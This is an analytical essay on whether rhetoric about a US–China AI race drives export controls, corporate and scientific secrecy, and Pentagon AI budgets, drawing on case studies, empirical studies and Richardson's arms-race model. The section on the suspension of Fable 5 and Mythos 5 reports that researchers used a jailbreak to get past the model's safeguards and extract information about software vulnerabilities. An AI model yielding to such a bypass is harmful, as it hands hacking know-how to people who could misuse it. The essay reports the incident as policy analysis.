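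The midterm elections fell five days after the first report, and the Democrats won both chambers. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes the momentum for tougher controls to the elections and the scrutiny of Nvidia. The result gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before they lost control of Congress in January. Paul Heer, a former American intelligence officer for East Asia, said in the Truthout article that the result might also allow Republicans who no longer feared Trump to vote for export controls.

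Much of the legislation was well under way before the first report. Eastland writes that the three bills had been in the works for months and underwent minimal changes. The rule of 16 November requires data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. It came eighteen days after the first report, but it was already being prepared, so the timing does not show that the report caused it. The National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", and Nvidia had said in July that the proposal could have a material effect on its business. The controversy may still have brought the rule forward or changed who was in charge of it. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although it is formally a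 Commerce Department rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been publicly blaming Commerce for failing to blacklist Megaspeed.

The surge in rhetoric may not have been mainly about China. Chinese analysts quoted in the Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* saw their country as collateral damage in an American fight over big technology companies, in which many Democrats mostly wanted to portray Trump as corrupt. Senator Ted Cruz, usually a hawk on China, said Huang's reinstatement was good for America. The episode also strengthened calls to regulate AI at home. WPXI reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Huang's conduct as proof that technology executives can't police themselves. Critics of the race narrative say that talk of China holds off such regulation, but here talk of China and calls for regulation rose together. This is weak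 evidence against the critics, because a single scandal could produce both.

The Match Act partly avoids the problem of new information. It covers machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, and a report about diverted Nvidia chips is no new reason to restrict Dutch machines. Yet Senator Pete Ricketts, who sponsored the bill, cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed when he called for its passage, and it advanced with the other two bills. Its progress therefore looks more like an effect of rhetoric than the Chip Security Act's does. But the sponsors were pushing all three bills into the same package, and the elections affected all of them. Negotiators also softened the Match Act's ban on servicing machines already in China to a licence requirement.

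A better comparison would use China provisions from the same defence bill that are unrelated to chips, such as limits on buying Chinese drones or batteries. The elections would affect those provisions too, but the allegations about diversion would not. If the non-chip provisions also gained support after 29 October, and by more than similar provisions did after earlier elections, general hostility towards China would be a likely cause. If only the chip bills gained support, the allegations or Nvidia's loss of influence would explain more of the increase.

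## Secrecy: security rhetoric, commercial interest and fear of misuse

Critics of the race narrative blame it for secrecy as well as for export controls. Secrecy in AI includes companies withholding models or the details of how they built them, governments barring foreigners from using a technology, and scientists no longer working with colleagues abroad. Security rhetoric could cause all of these. So could the rivalry itself, commercial competition, or fear that someone will misuse a dangerous system, but each cause should leave different evidence.

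| Cause | Who loses access | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rhetoric | People from the country that speakers name, including those who pose no particular risk | Soon after speeches, without a new incident or capability | The nation's survival |
| Rivalry | The rival's government, army and companies, while allies keep access | After the rival gains a capability or tries to steal one | Espionage or military use by particular states |
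| Commercial competition | Competitors at home and abroad, while paying customers keep the product | When a product launches or competitors get close | Competition, or something that sounds better |
| Fear of misuse | Anyone who might do harm, whatever their nationality | After a new capability appears or a safeguard fails | Particular harms, such as fraud or hacking |

The stated reason is the weakest of these pieces of evidence, since a company can easily call a trade secret a safety measure. Who loses access is usually more informative, because shutting out the wrong people is expensive. Security rhetoric and rivalry will often have similar effects, as both lead Washington to exclude Chinese users. To separate them, a researcher has to look at the timing and at whether the restriction affects people whom no security assessment had singled out.

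### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but did not release the full version. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (OpenAI, 2019) attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and listed examples, including misleading news articles, impersonation and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the training data and code. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

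Almost all of this fits fear of misuse. OpenAI withheld the model from both Americans and foreigners, named the harms it expected, and lifted the restriction after watching for those harms. It also published enough about its method that two young researchers from Brown University recreated the full model by August, which a company guarding a trade secret would have tried to prevent.

OpenAI did not cite China as a reason for withholding the model. The timing alone might suggest race rhetoric, because President Trump had signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI three days before the announcement, and Sam Altman had used the Chinese threat to ask for government money in 2017. Commercial interest is a better rival explanation. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and a model supposedly too dangerous to release attracts attention. That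 might explain the publicity, but it explains the secrecy less well, since OpenAI gave the model away within nine months.

In March 2023, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but kept secret how it had made the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Three years earlier, OpenAI had published the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and a list of its data sources.

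The timing supports Sutskever's explanation, because between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and begun charging for a version of it, and Google had announced a competing product. Fear of misuse explains the filters OpenAI put on GPT-4 better than it explains hiding the number of parameters. But the safety argument has some merit, because details of the training could help someone build a similar model without filters.

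The "competitive landscape" might have included Chinese laboratories. OpenAI could not have published the details for everyone except China, so the fact that it withheld them from everyone doesn't show whether it had China in mind. The system card that OpenAI published with the report gives some indication of its concerns. OpenAI wrote that "racing dynamics" might lower safety standards, and forecasters it had consulted thought that delaying the launch by a further six months, or publicising it more quietly, would reduce the danger. OpenAI was therefore worried about speeding up a race among developers, and nothing in the documents indicates that it withheld the details to stop China from winning one.

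People can also use race rhetoric to argue for openness. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to release open models so that the world builds on American technology. A few weeks later, OpenAI released the weights of two models, its first open language models since GPT-2, and presented them partly as a way to spread democratic AI. The success of DeepSeek's open models had also given OpenAI a commercial reason to release them. Still, anyone who claims that race rhetoric produces secrecy has to explain why it also produced arguments for releasing models openly.

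### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted model Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before it exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models down for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

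US–China relations had hardly changed in those three days. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable 5 shortly before its release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The new factor was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and used it to extract information about software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and one called export controls "a last resort", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

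The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. A senior official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) also blamed the company's response. Both sides gave self-interested accounts, but they agreed that the argument was about a failed safeguard.

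The suspension also ended when Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised to report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. No change in Chinese conduct or in American rhetoric about China seems to explain the timing.

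Fear of misuse explains the timing very well but not who lost access. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital could not. The law probably accounts for much of this. Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, whereas export law gave Lutnick a quick way to restrict foreigners. Officials who want to stop everyone from misusing a model may therefore use a power that applies only to foreigners, so the choice of target is a less reliable sign of motive than the table suggests.

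Rivalry was part of the legal reasoning for the export limits. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what they would use the models for. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports, from one unnamed source, that officials also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. If that report is correct, suspected espionage was part of the reason for the limits.

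But the order was much broader than that concern required. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, while Lutnick's order covered all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented and notes that a customer with employees in Canada went to court over it. The breadth does not rule out rivalry as a motive, because a Chinese agency could pose as a Canadian customer. But when Lutnick first relaxed the order, on 26 June, he made access depend more on whether the government trusted an organisation than on a user's nationality. Approved organisations and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again, and his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return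 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff.

There is little evidence that security rhetoric triggered the order. The public statements that most resemble it came afterward. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who wrote "America First. Always" the day after the order, without mentioning China. Lutnick referred to "America's leadership in AI" when he restored access, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. His original order was a confidential letter, which is poorly suited to persuading an audience. Wæver might still count the letter as a security speech act, because it was meant to change what Anthropic was allowed to do. Whether it succeeded would then depend on whether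 export law covers remote use of a model, which the customer disputes in the lawsuit.

Commercial secrecy does not explain the suspension, since Anthropic was losing sales and wanted the models back online. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from a shutdown. A political grudge is more plausible. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it left comparable OpenAI models alone. Sacks denied any connection. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company affected. The available evidence suggests that fear of misuse led to the suspension, and that US–China rivalry shaped its legal form and perhaps contributed to the motive.

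### What happened to US–China science

The best causal evidence on secrecy comes from studies of scientific collaboration, which have comparison groups that these company decisions lack. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, warned universities about undisclosed foreign ties and began investigating scientists. That November the Justice Department launched its China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage, and some of its cases were against academics. Jeffrey Mervis reported in Science in 2023 that the NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists, of whom 103 lost their jobs.

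*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines how the investigations affected American research, using publications from 2010 to 2021 by more than 113,000 scientists. Its difference-in-differences design compares the change in output among scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with the change among similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when the impact of the papers was taken into account.

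The fall was larger in fields that had received more NIH money. This suggests that enforcement mattered, because the NIH has most power over scientists who depend on its grants, while hostile speeches could discourage a scientist in any field. The results for later years are harder to interpret because the pandemic disrupted work with China differently from work with other countries, such as Germany. The study covers the life sciences, so its results may not apply to AI.

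*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) compares Chinese researchers who had previously written papers with Americans to those who had written with Europeans. After the China Initiative began, the average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell. The most productive researchers were hurt most. But researchers who lost American partners could look for European ones, which might affect the comparison group too. The study would then understate the harm if the newcomers displaced researchers in that group, and overstate it if they helped them.

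Secrecy also affects where people study. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues used CVs and publications to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6%, which Flynn and colleagues associate with rising anti-Chinese sentiment.

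They also found that scientists in China sharply reduced their citations of American work, while American scientists did not cite Chinese work less. Scientists don't need a visa or a grant agency's approval to cite a paper, so American rules can't have caused this decline directly, and a change in attitudes is a more plausible cause. But Chinese science was also improving quickly, so scientists there may have had more good domestic papers to cite.

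*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities about their fears. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. These answers make a chilling effect very believable, but the survey has no comparison group or earlier baseline, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to respond.

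### Separating speeches from investigations

The three comparative studies estimate the combined effect of several pressures. A scientist who stopped working with a Chinese colleague in 2019 might have feared an investigation, a refused visa for a student, or the suspicion of her neighbours. Security rhetoric probably contributed to the suspicion and may have contributed to the investigations and visa refusals, but none of the studies measures its separate effect. Critics of the race narrative can fairly cite the studies as evidence that American security policy damaged science, but not as an estimate of the damage done by rhetoric.

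To isolate the rhetoric, a researcher could look for fields that officials named in speeches but did not cover with rules. Suppose she records the change in new US–China projects in four groups of fields, with these invented results:

| | Covered by rules | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Named in speeches | −25% | −12% |
| Not named | −18% | −5% |

Projects fell by 5% even in fields that officials neither named nor restricted. Being named in speeches is associated with a further fall of 7 percentage points, whether or not the field was also restricted, and restrictions are associated with a further fall of 13 points. A researcher who compared only the fields that were both named and restricted with those that were neither would find a gap of 20 points, and could easily attribute all of it to whichever cause she was studying.

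Officials single out fields with military uses, and scientists in those fields may expect new rules. A researcher should therefore match the fields officials name with unnamed ones that have similar military relevance and already worked with China to a similar extent, and check that both groups were on similar trends before the speeches.

Timing would also help separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the measures that followed. In February 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told the Senate that China was a "whole-of-society threat" and raised concerns about Chinese students and academics. The State Department shortened some Chinese students' visas in June, and the NIH and the Justice Department acted later that year. For about four months, then, scientists had heard the warning but faced few of the new measures. Journal articles take too long to publish to show such a brief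 effect. Computer scientists would be better subjects than biologists because they often post papers online as soon as they finish them. New joint grant applications would be better evidence still.

The end of the China Initiative provides another test. On 23 February 2022 the Justice Department dropped the name, partly because it had contributed to a perception of bias, but said it would keep prosecuting Chinese espionage. If collaboration recovered soon afterwards, the label itself may have done harm. Xie and colleagues' survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, so a researcher could compare answers from before and after the announcement. But people who reply late to surveys differ from those who reply early, and fear is unlikely to disappear in a month, so finding no difference would show very little.

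### Secrecy in China

Chinese secrecy supports the rivalry explanation better. Weeks after DeepSeek's R1 gave China something new to protect, Chinese officials advised AI leaders to avoid the United States, as The Wall Street Journal first reported in early 2025. According to that report, the officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request. Executives who travelled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards.

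DeepSeek still published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models private. A newcomer gains users and prestige by giving its model away, so commercial interest probably explains this difference better than either government's rhetoric.

One Chinese restriction has a documented link to American writing about China. In 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off foreign universities' access to some of its collections. Lingling Wei reported in The Wall Street Journal that May that a series of American think-tank reports had helped prompt Beijing's wider limits on foreign access to data. Some of those reports, including work by CSET, had used public Chinese records to study the army's purchases of AI. This evidence is more direct than any in the American cases, but the reports both described China as a military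 problem and showed Beijing how much foreigners could learn from its public records. An official indifferent to American rhetoric would still have wanted to close those sources. Exposure would be the likelier cause if Beijing also restricted records after reports had used them in a neutral tone.

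## Military investment: reaction to a rival or response to talk

The Chinese purchasing records behind some of those think-tank reports are also the best public evidence of what China's army spends on AI. We need to know what China was buying to judge whether the Pentagon is reacting to it. The claim that the Pentagon is responding to talk also depends on this information, because it requires showing that the Pentagon's budget grew by more than Chinese conduct can explain. The records allow only a rough test of either claim.

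### What China spends

China announces its total defence budget every year but gives no figure for AI, so researchers use contracts to estimate one. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET searched about 66,000 notices that the Chinese military had published between April and November 2020, and found 343 contracts related to AI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), they estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Two years earlier, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, also of CSET, had estimated that the Chinese government spent between $300 million and $2.7 billion on military AI research in 2018.

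Secret contracts don't appear in public notices, so researchers have to extrapolate any total from the contracts the army advertised. They also have to decide whether a drone with some image recognition counts as AI. A later CSET study by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou found 2,857 award notices related to AI for 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 sample. That would fit a large increase in spending, but the two teams collected their notices differently, and the number of contracts is weak evidence of their value.

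The $1.6 billion figure still entered American budget politics. When the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2023, Fox News wrote that China was "reportedly" spending about $1.6 billion, and quoted a cybersecurity executive who thought the increase would bring the United States close to China in "the arms race of our generation". If the number came from CSET, as seems likely, the article compared an American request for research and development with an estimate of Chinese purchases based on 2020 contracts.

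### What the Pentagon asks for

Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and presents the rise as part of the race narrative's success. Pentagon documents confirm both figures. The department requested $841 million for fiscal 2021 and, according to its *Defense Budget Overview* (2023), $1.8 billion for fiscal 2024. AI's share of the defence budget rose from about 0.12% to 0.21%, so the increase was not only due to growth in the overall budget.

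These are requests to Congress, which may grant more or less. The administration published them in February 2020 and March 2023, earlier than the fiscal years suggest.

| Fiscal year | Published | Request | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | March 2019 | $927 million | AI and machine learning |
| 2021 | February 2020 | $841 million | AI |
| 2022 | May 2021 | $874 million | AI |
| 2023 | March 2022 | No figure | |
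| 2024 | March 2023 | $1.8 billion | AI, with workforce training and data management |
| 2025 | March 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | June–July 2025 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| 2027 | April 2026 | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control |

The measured growth depends on the starting year. Starting one year earlier, with the $927 million that the Department of Defense requested for fiscal 2020, gives an increase of slightly less than double in four years. Some of the increase may also come from a change in what was counted as AI spending. Slides from the Department of Defense (2020) describe the AI money for 2021 as continuing two "pathfinders", Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, while the 2024 figure also included workforce training and data modernisation across the whole department.

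Officials could not immediately list the programmes that made up the $1.8 billion request for 2025 when DefenseScoop (2024) asked. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, had already tried to establish where the Pentagon's research money for AI was going.

The 2026 request can't extend the series because the summary in the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) lists $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems but no total for AI. The $13.4 billion could include remotely piloted aircraft that use no AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, an official told reporters that this was the first budget to give autonomy its own section. Sherman (2025) points out in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* that the money was scattered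 across hundreds of entries.

The following year the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, requested $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control in its *Overview* (2026). Joint command and control means linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. The request is about 18 times the 2024 figure for both, including the $1.4 billion that the 2024 budget listed separately for command and control. It is more than 32 times the 2024 figure for AI alone.

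Most of the new money, $46 billion, would pay for building an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers in secure data centres over several years. Without it, the request comes to $12.5 billion, about four times the combined figure for 2024. The $46 billion was also far from certain when the administration requested it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places it outside the ordinary defence budget, in a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass in a separate bill.

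Drones account for another large increase. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the request for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, rose from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year. The Department of War says it is building on "lessons learned from recent conflicts", and its *Budget Overview* (2026) calls drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation. The department does not name the conflicts, but the war in Ukraine is the obvious one. Generals who watched cheap drones destroy tanks there had a reason to buy drones regardless of China's AI programme or speeches about it.

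The stated reasons for the AI Arsenal are mixed. The main budget book says the United States needs it "to win the AI arms race". The book on the $350 billion package justifies the same $46 billion on more mundane grounds, saying the department has been wasting money by buying scattered clusters of chips. Meanwhile, the department's general language about China had become milder. In 2025 it warned of China's "unprecedented military buildup" and the direct threat it posed. In 2026 it promised to deter China "through strength, not confrontation" and endorsed President Trump's aim of a stable relationship. The AI request therefore grew most in a year when official alarm about China had eased, which counts against a simple link between that alarm and the budget. Talk of an AI race had not eased, though, so it could still have contributed to the increase.

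### Plans that came before the race narrative

American military planning for AI began before China's national AI plan of July 2017 and the American alarm that followed. In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched what became known as the Third Offset strategy. The name refers to two earlier attempts to offset an enemy's larger forces with better technology, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with stealth aircraft and precision weapons from the 1970s.

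Hagel's memorandum warned that potential adversaries had been modernising their forces while the United States fought two long land wars. In a speech the same day, he named Russia and China and listed what worried him, including their submarines, longer-range missiles and cyber weapons. He did not list Chinese AI, but he mentioned robotics, autonomous systems and big data among his remedies.

AI soon became more central to the strategy. In December 2015, Hagel's deputy secretary, Robert Work, put learning machines first among its five main technologies and said that China was already investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. Budget plans in 2016 set aside about $18 billion over five years for the whole strategy, of which AI was only one part.

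The order of events rules out the AI race narrative as the origin of these plans, but not security rhetoric in general. Hagel warned that American military superiority was eroding and asked for new spending in the same speech. Under the coding rule, his warning does not count as securitizing rhetoric because he did not say that the nation's survival was at stake. But it would be artificial to describe the Third Offset as a military plan whose rhetoric came later.

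Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known early AI programme, fits the realist explanation less well because it began as a solution to a practical problem in the war against Islamic State. Robert Work set it up on 26 April 2017, three months before China's plan. His memorandum gave "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors" as a general reason for adopting AI, but the project's first task was to sort through drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, because the military was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch.

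The officer in charge, Colonel Drew Cukor, said that July that "we are in an AI arms race", but he was talking about the large internet companies. Because he said it shortly before China published its plan, a researcher searching for the phrase could easily mistake it for an early example of the race narrative about China.

Either rivalry over AI or talk of it could explain what Maven became, but neither explains why it exists. By early 2019, according to Joint Base San Antonio, the official presenting the 2020 budget was describing peer threats from Russia and China, which were modernising "at an unprecedented rate". The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related network for directing fire.

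There is little short-run evidence that prominent warnings increased the *size* of AI budget requests. Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned about China's AI ambitions in 2019, and the next AI request was 9% lower. The National Security Commission on AI called in March 2021 for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and the request two months later was 4% higher. In July 2023, Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, a claim that can't be confirmed from public contract records. The next request stayed at $1.8 billion. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, explained that legal limits on the total budget had forced choices, but she also cited China's rapid modernisation as a reason for future growth.

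These comparisons are a little unfair to the critics. The armed services start work on a budget more than a year before the president sends it to Congress, so a speech in November can have little effect on a request the following February. The doubling of March 2023 came two years after the commission's report, a plausible delay if the report had an effect. But China also kept modernising its forces during those two years, and AI systems improved, so the timing doesn't show whether the commission had any influence.

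In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security found that close study of American initiatives had shaped early Chinese military thinking about AI. This is evidence that the Chinese military was reacting to the United States, but the Third Offset included both speeches and programmes. Chinese officers would have had good reason to respond to the programmes even if Hagel had announced them in bland terms.

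### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, gave arms races their standard mathematical form in the 1930s. Let *x* be American military spending on AI and *y* be Chinese spending. In his model, they change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending. The terms *a* and *b* are restraints, because the more a country already spends, the harder it is to add more. The legal limits that Hicks described would act as such a restraint. The terms *g* and *h* are drives that do not depend on the rival's spending. Richardson thought of them as grievances and ambitions, but they could equally include lobbying or a promising new technology.

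Both budgets stop changing when

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*) / (*ab* − *kl*),

provided that *ab* is greater than *kl*. If it is not, the reactions overpower the restraints and spending grows without limit.

Rhetoric could raise *g* in the American equation by persuading officials that America must dominate AI whatever anyone else does, or raise *k* by persuading them that every Chinese advance is a mortal danger. Suppose that *a* and *b* are 1, *k* and *l* are 0.5, and *g* and *h* are 10. The table shows where spending settles, and what happens if China's own drive, *h*, then falls from 10 to 5.

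| | American spending | Chinese spending | Fall in American spending after *h* drops to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20 | 20 | 3.3 |
| *g* raised to 15 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| *k* raised to 0.7 | 26.2 | 23.1 | 5.4 |

Budgets alone barely distinguish the two kinds of rhetoric, since both raise American spending to about 26 and Chinese spending to about 23. The difference appears only when China cuts its spending. If rhetoric has raised *g*, Americans then cut theirs no more than they would have before, but if it has raised *k*, they cut considerably more because they have become more sensitive to China's spending.

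The distinction matters for the critics' claim about a spiral. With these values, increasing *g* can only raise the level at which both sides settle, not produce a runaway race. Increasing *k* could produce one, but only if *k* reached 2, meaning that the Americans would add two dollars of spending for every extra dollar China spent.

If China's own ambition, *h*, had instead grown to 15 while everything else stayed at its starting value, Chinese spending would settle at 26.7 and American spending at 23.3. In principle, a researcher could therefore tell whose ambition had changed by checking whose budget had grown more. But that gap is only about 14%, which would be hard to detect when the highest estimate of Chinese spending on military AI research in 2018 was nine times the lowest.

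A rise in *g* would not prove that rhetoric was responsible, because Ukraine's use of drones, tension over Taiwan or better chips could also raise it.

### Using a change in the rival as a test

The informative test is how American spending responds to a change in China, but it takes time. If each unit of time in the model is a year, American spending would be down by 0.7 after the first year in the *g* case and by 0.9 in the *k* case, a difference too small to detect in a budget of 26. After three years, it would be down by 2.2 and 3.3 respectively.

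In the model, a rise in Chinese effort separates the effects of rivalry and rhetoric as well as a fall does. A rise is less useful in practice because it also gives speakers in Washington something new to warn about, as DeepSeek's R1 did in January 2025. The AI request was far larger by the next year, but the drone war and the spending package may also have contributed, and R1 was a commercial model. A fall in Chinese effort would be a cleaner test because few people would make speeches about it.

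In January 2024, Bloomberg reported that American intelligence had found corruption in China's missile forces so severe that some missiles contained water instead of fuel. If American budgets react strongly to Chinese strength, this finding should lower later requests for weapons meant to counter those missiles. It does not show whether the AI request reacted to Chinese strength, because that request came out two months later under the legal limits on the budget and had little to do with the condition of China's missiles.

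The missile report also exposes a weakness in the model. American officials can't observe *y*, so they react to an estimate of it. Suppose they respond to China as they always did, with *k* at 0.5, but believe that it spends 40% more than it does. They will then behave exactly like officials with accurate information and a *k* of 0.7, since 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Both cases will produce the same budgets, and the same response to a fall in *h*.

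Rhetoric might therefore work by inflating the estimate of Chinese spending, as it did with the supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s. To test this, a researcher would have to compare what officials believed about Chinese spending with later, better estimates. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that differing views of the threat, both within and between the administration and Congress, have contributed to debates over weapons funding.

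### What studies of real arms races have found

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. He added up the military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913 and compared each year's increase with the level already reached. The increases were about £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. Plotted against that level, they lay almost exactly on a straight line, as the model predicts. The fit is impressive, but it rests on only four points. Because the test adds the two alliances together, it also can't show who was reacting to whom.

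Later studies have found much less support for the arms-race model. In 1981, Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward examined American, Soviet and Chinese military spending and found little support for the model. Domestic conditions explained the budgets somewhat better. In *Arms Race Models and Econometric Applications*, Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith compared two pairs of neighbours with a long history of hostility. They found signs that India and Pakistan reacted to each other's military spending, but little evidence that Greece and Turkey did.

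Greek generals may still have paid attention to Turkey despite these results, because governments may react to particular weapons, or to a crisis, in ways that an annual total doesn't show. Poor data on the rival can also hide a reaction. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence from 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because it had decided that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had thought. The Soviet arsenal had not suddenly grown, but a study using the new figures would describe a different rival from the one American officials thought they faced in 1970.

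The studies can also find a reaction where none exists if an outside cause is raising both budgets. This is a serious risk with military AI because AI has been improving for everyone. The American and Chinese militaries would probably both be buying more of it even if neither knew what the other was doing.

There is not yet enough data to make a proper estimate for AI. The Pentagon has published perhaps six roughly comparable figures, and the public evidence on China consists of a few partial studies. Richardson's model has six unknown values, so the data are too sparse to estimate how much of the $58.5 billion resulted from speeches. The model is still useful for stating what the critics and the realists each predict.

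### Why private investment complicates the model

Richardson had governments and armaments in mind, but much of a military's strength in AI now comes from companies competing for customers. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She finds that scholars tend not to classify the whole AI competition as an arms race, mainly because AI has so many uses, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.

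Private investment makes *x* hard to define. Even the record request for 2027 is only about a fifth of the nearly $300 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025. The Pentagon gets some of the benefit cheaply through its GenAI.mil service, which gives staff across the department access to commercial models built mostly for other customers. A Chinese planner who looked only at the Pentagon's budget would underestimate American strength, so China may be reacting to Microsoft's data centres as well as to the defence bill. An analysis that left them out would make China's reaction look disproportionate.

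Companies also have reasons to spend that don't depend on China. OpenAI builds data centres partly because Google does, and both would keep building without a Chinese rival. As their models improve, the Pentagon finds more uses for them and *g* rises, whether or not anyone gives a speech about China. Companies may then use the race narrative to sell those models to the Pentagon, which would raise *g* again, and the budget would show only the combined increase.

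Richardson's equations also have no finish line, whereas companies and some officials believe that the first to build a sufficiently powerful AI will gain a lasting lead. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that adds a finish line by combining the security dilemma with a patent race. In that model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

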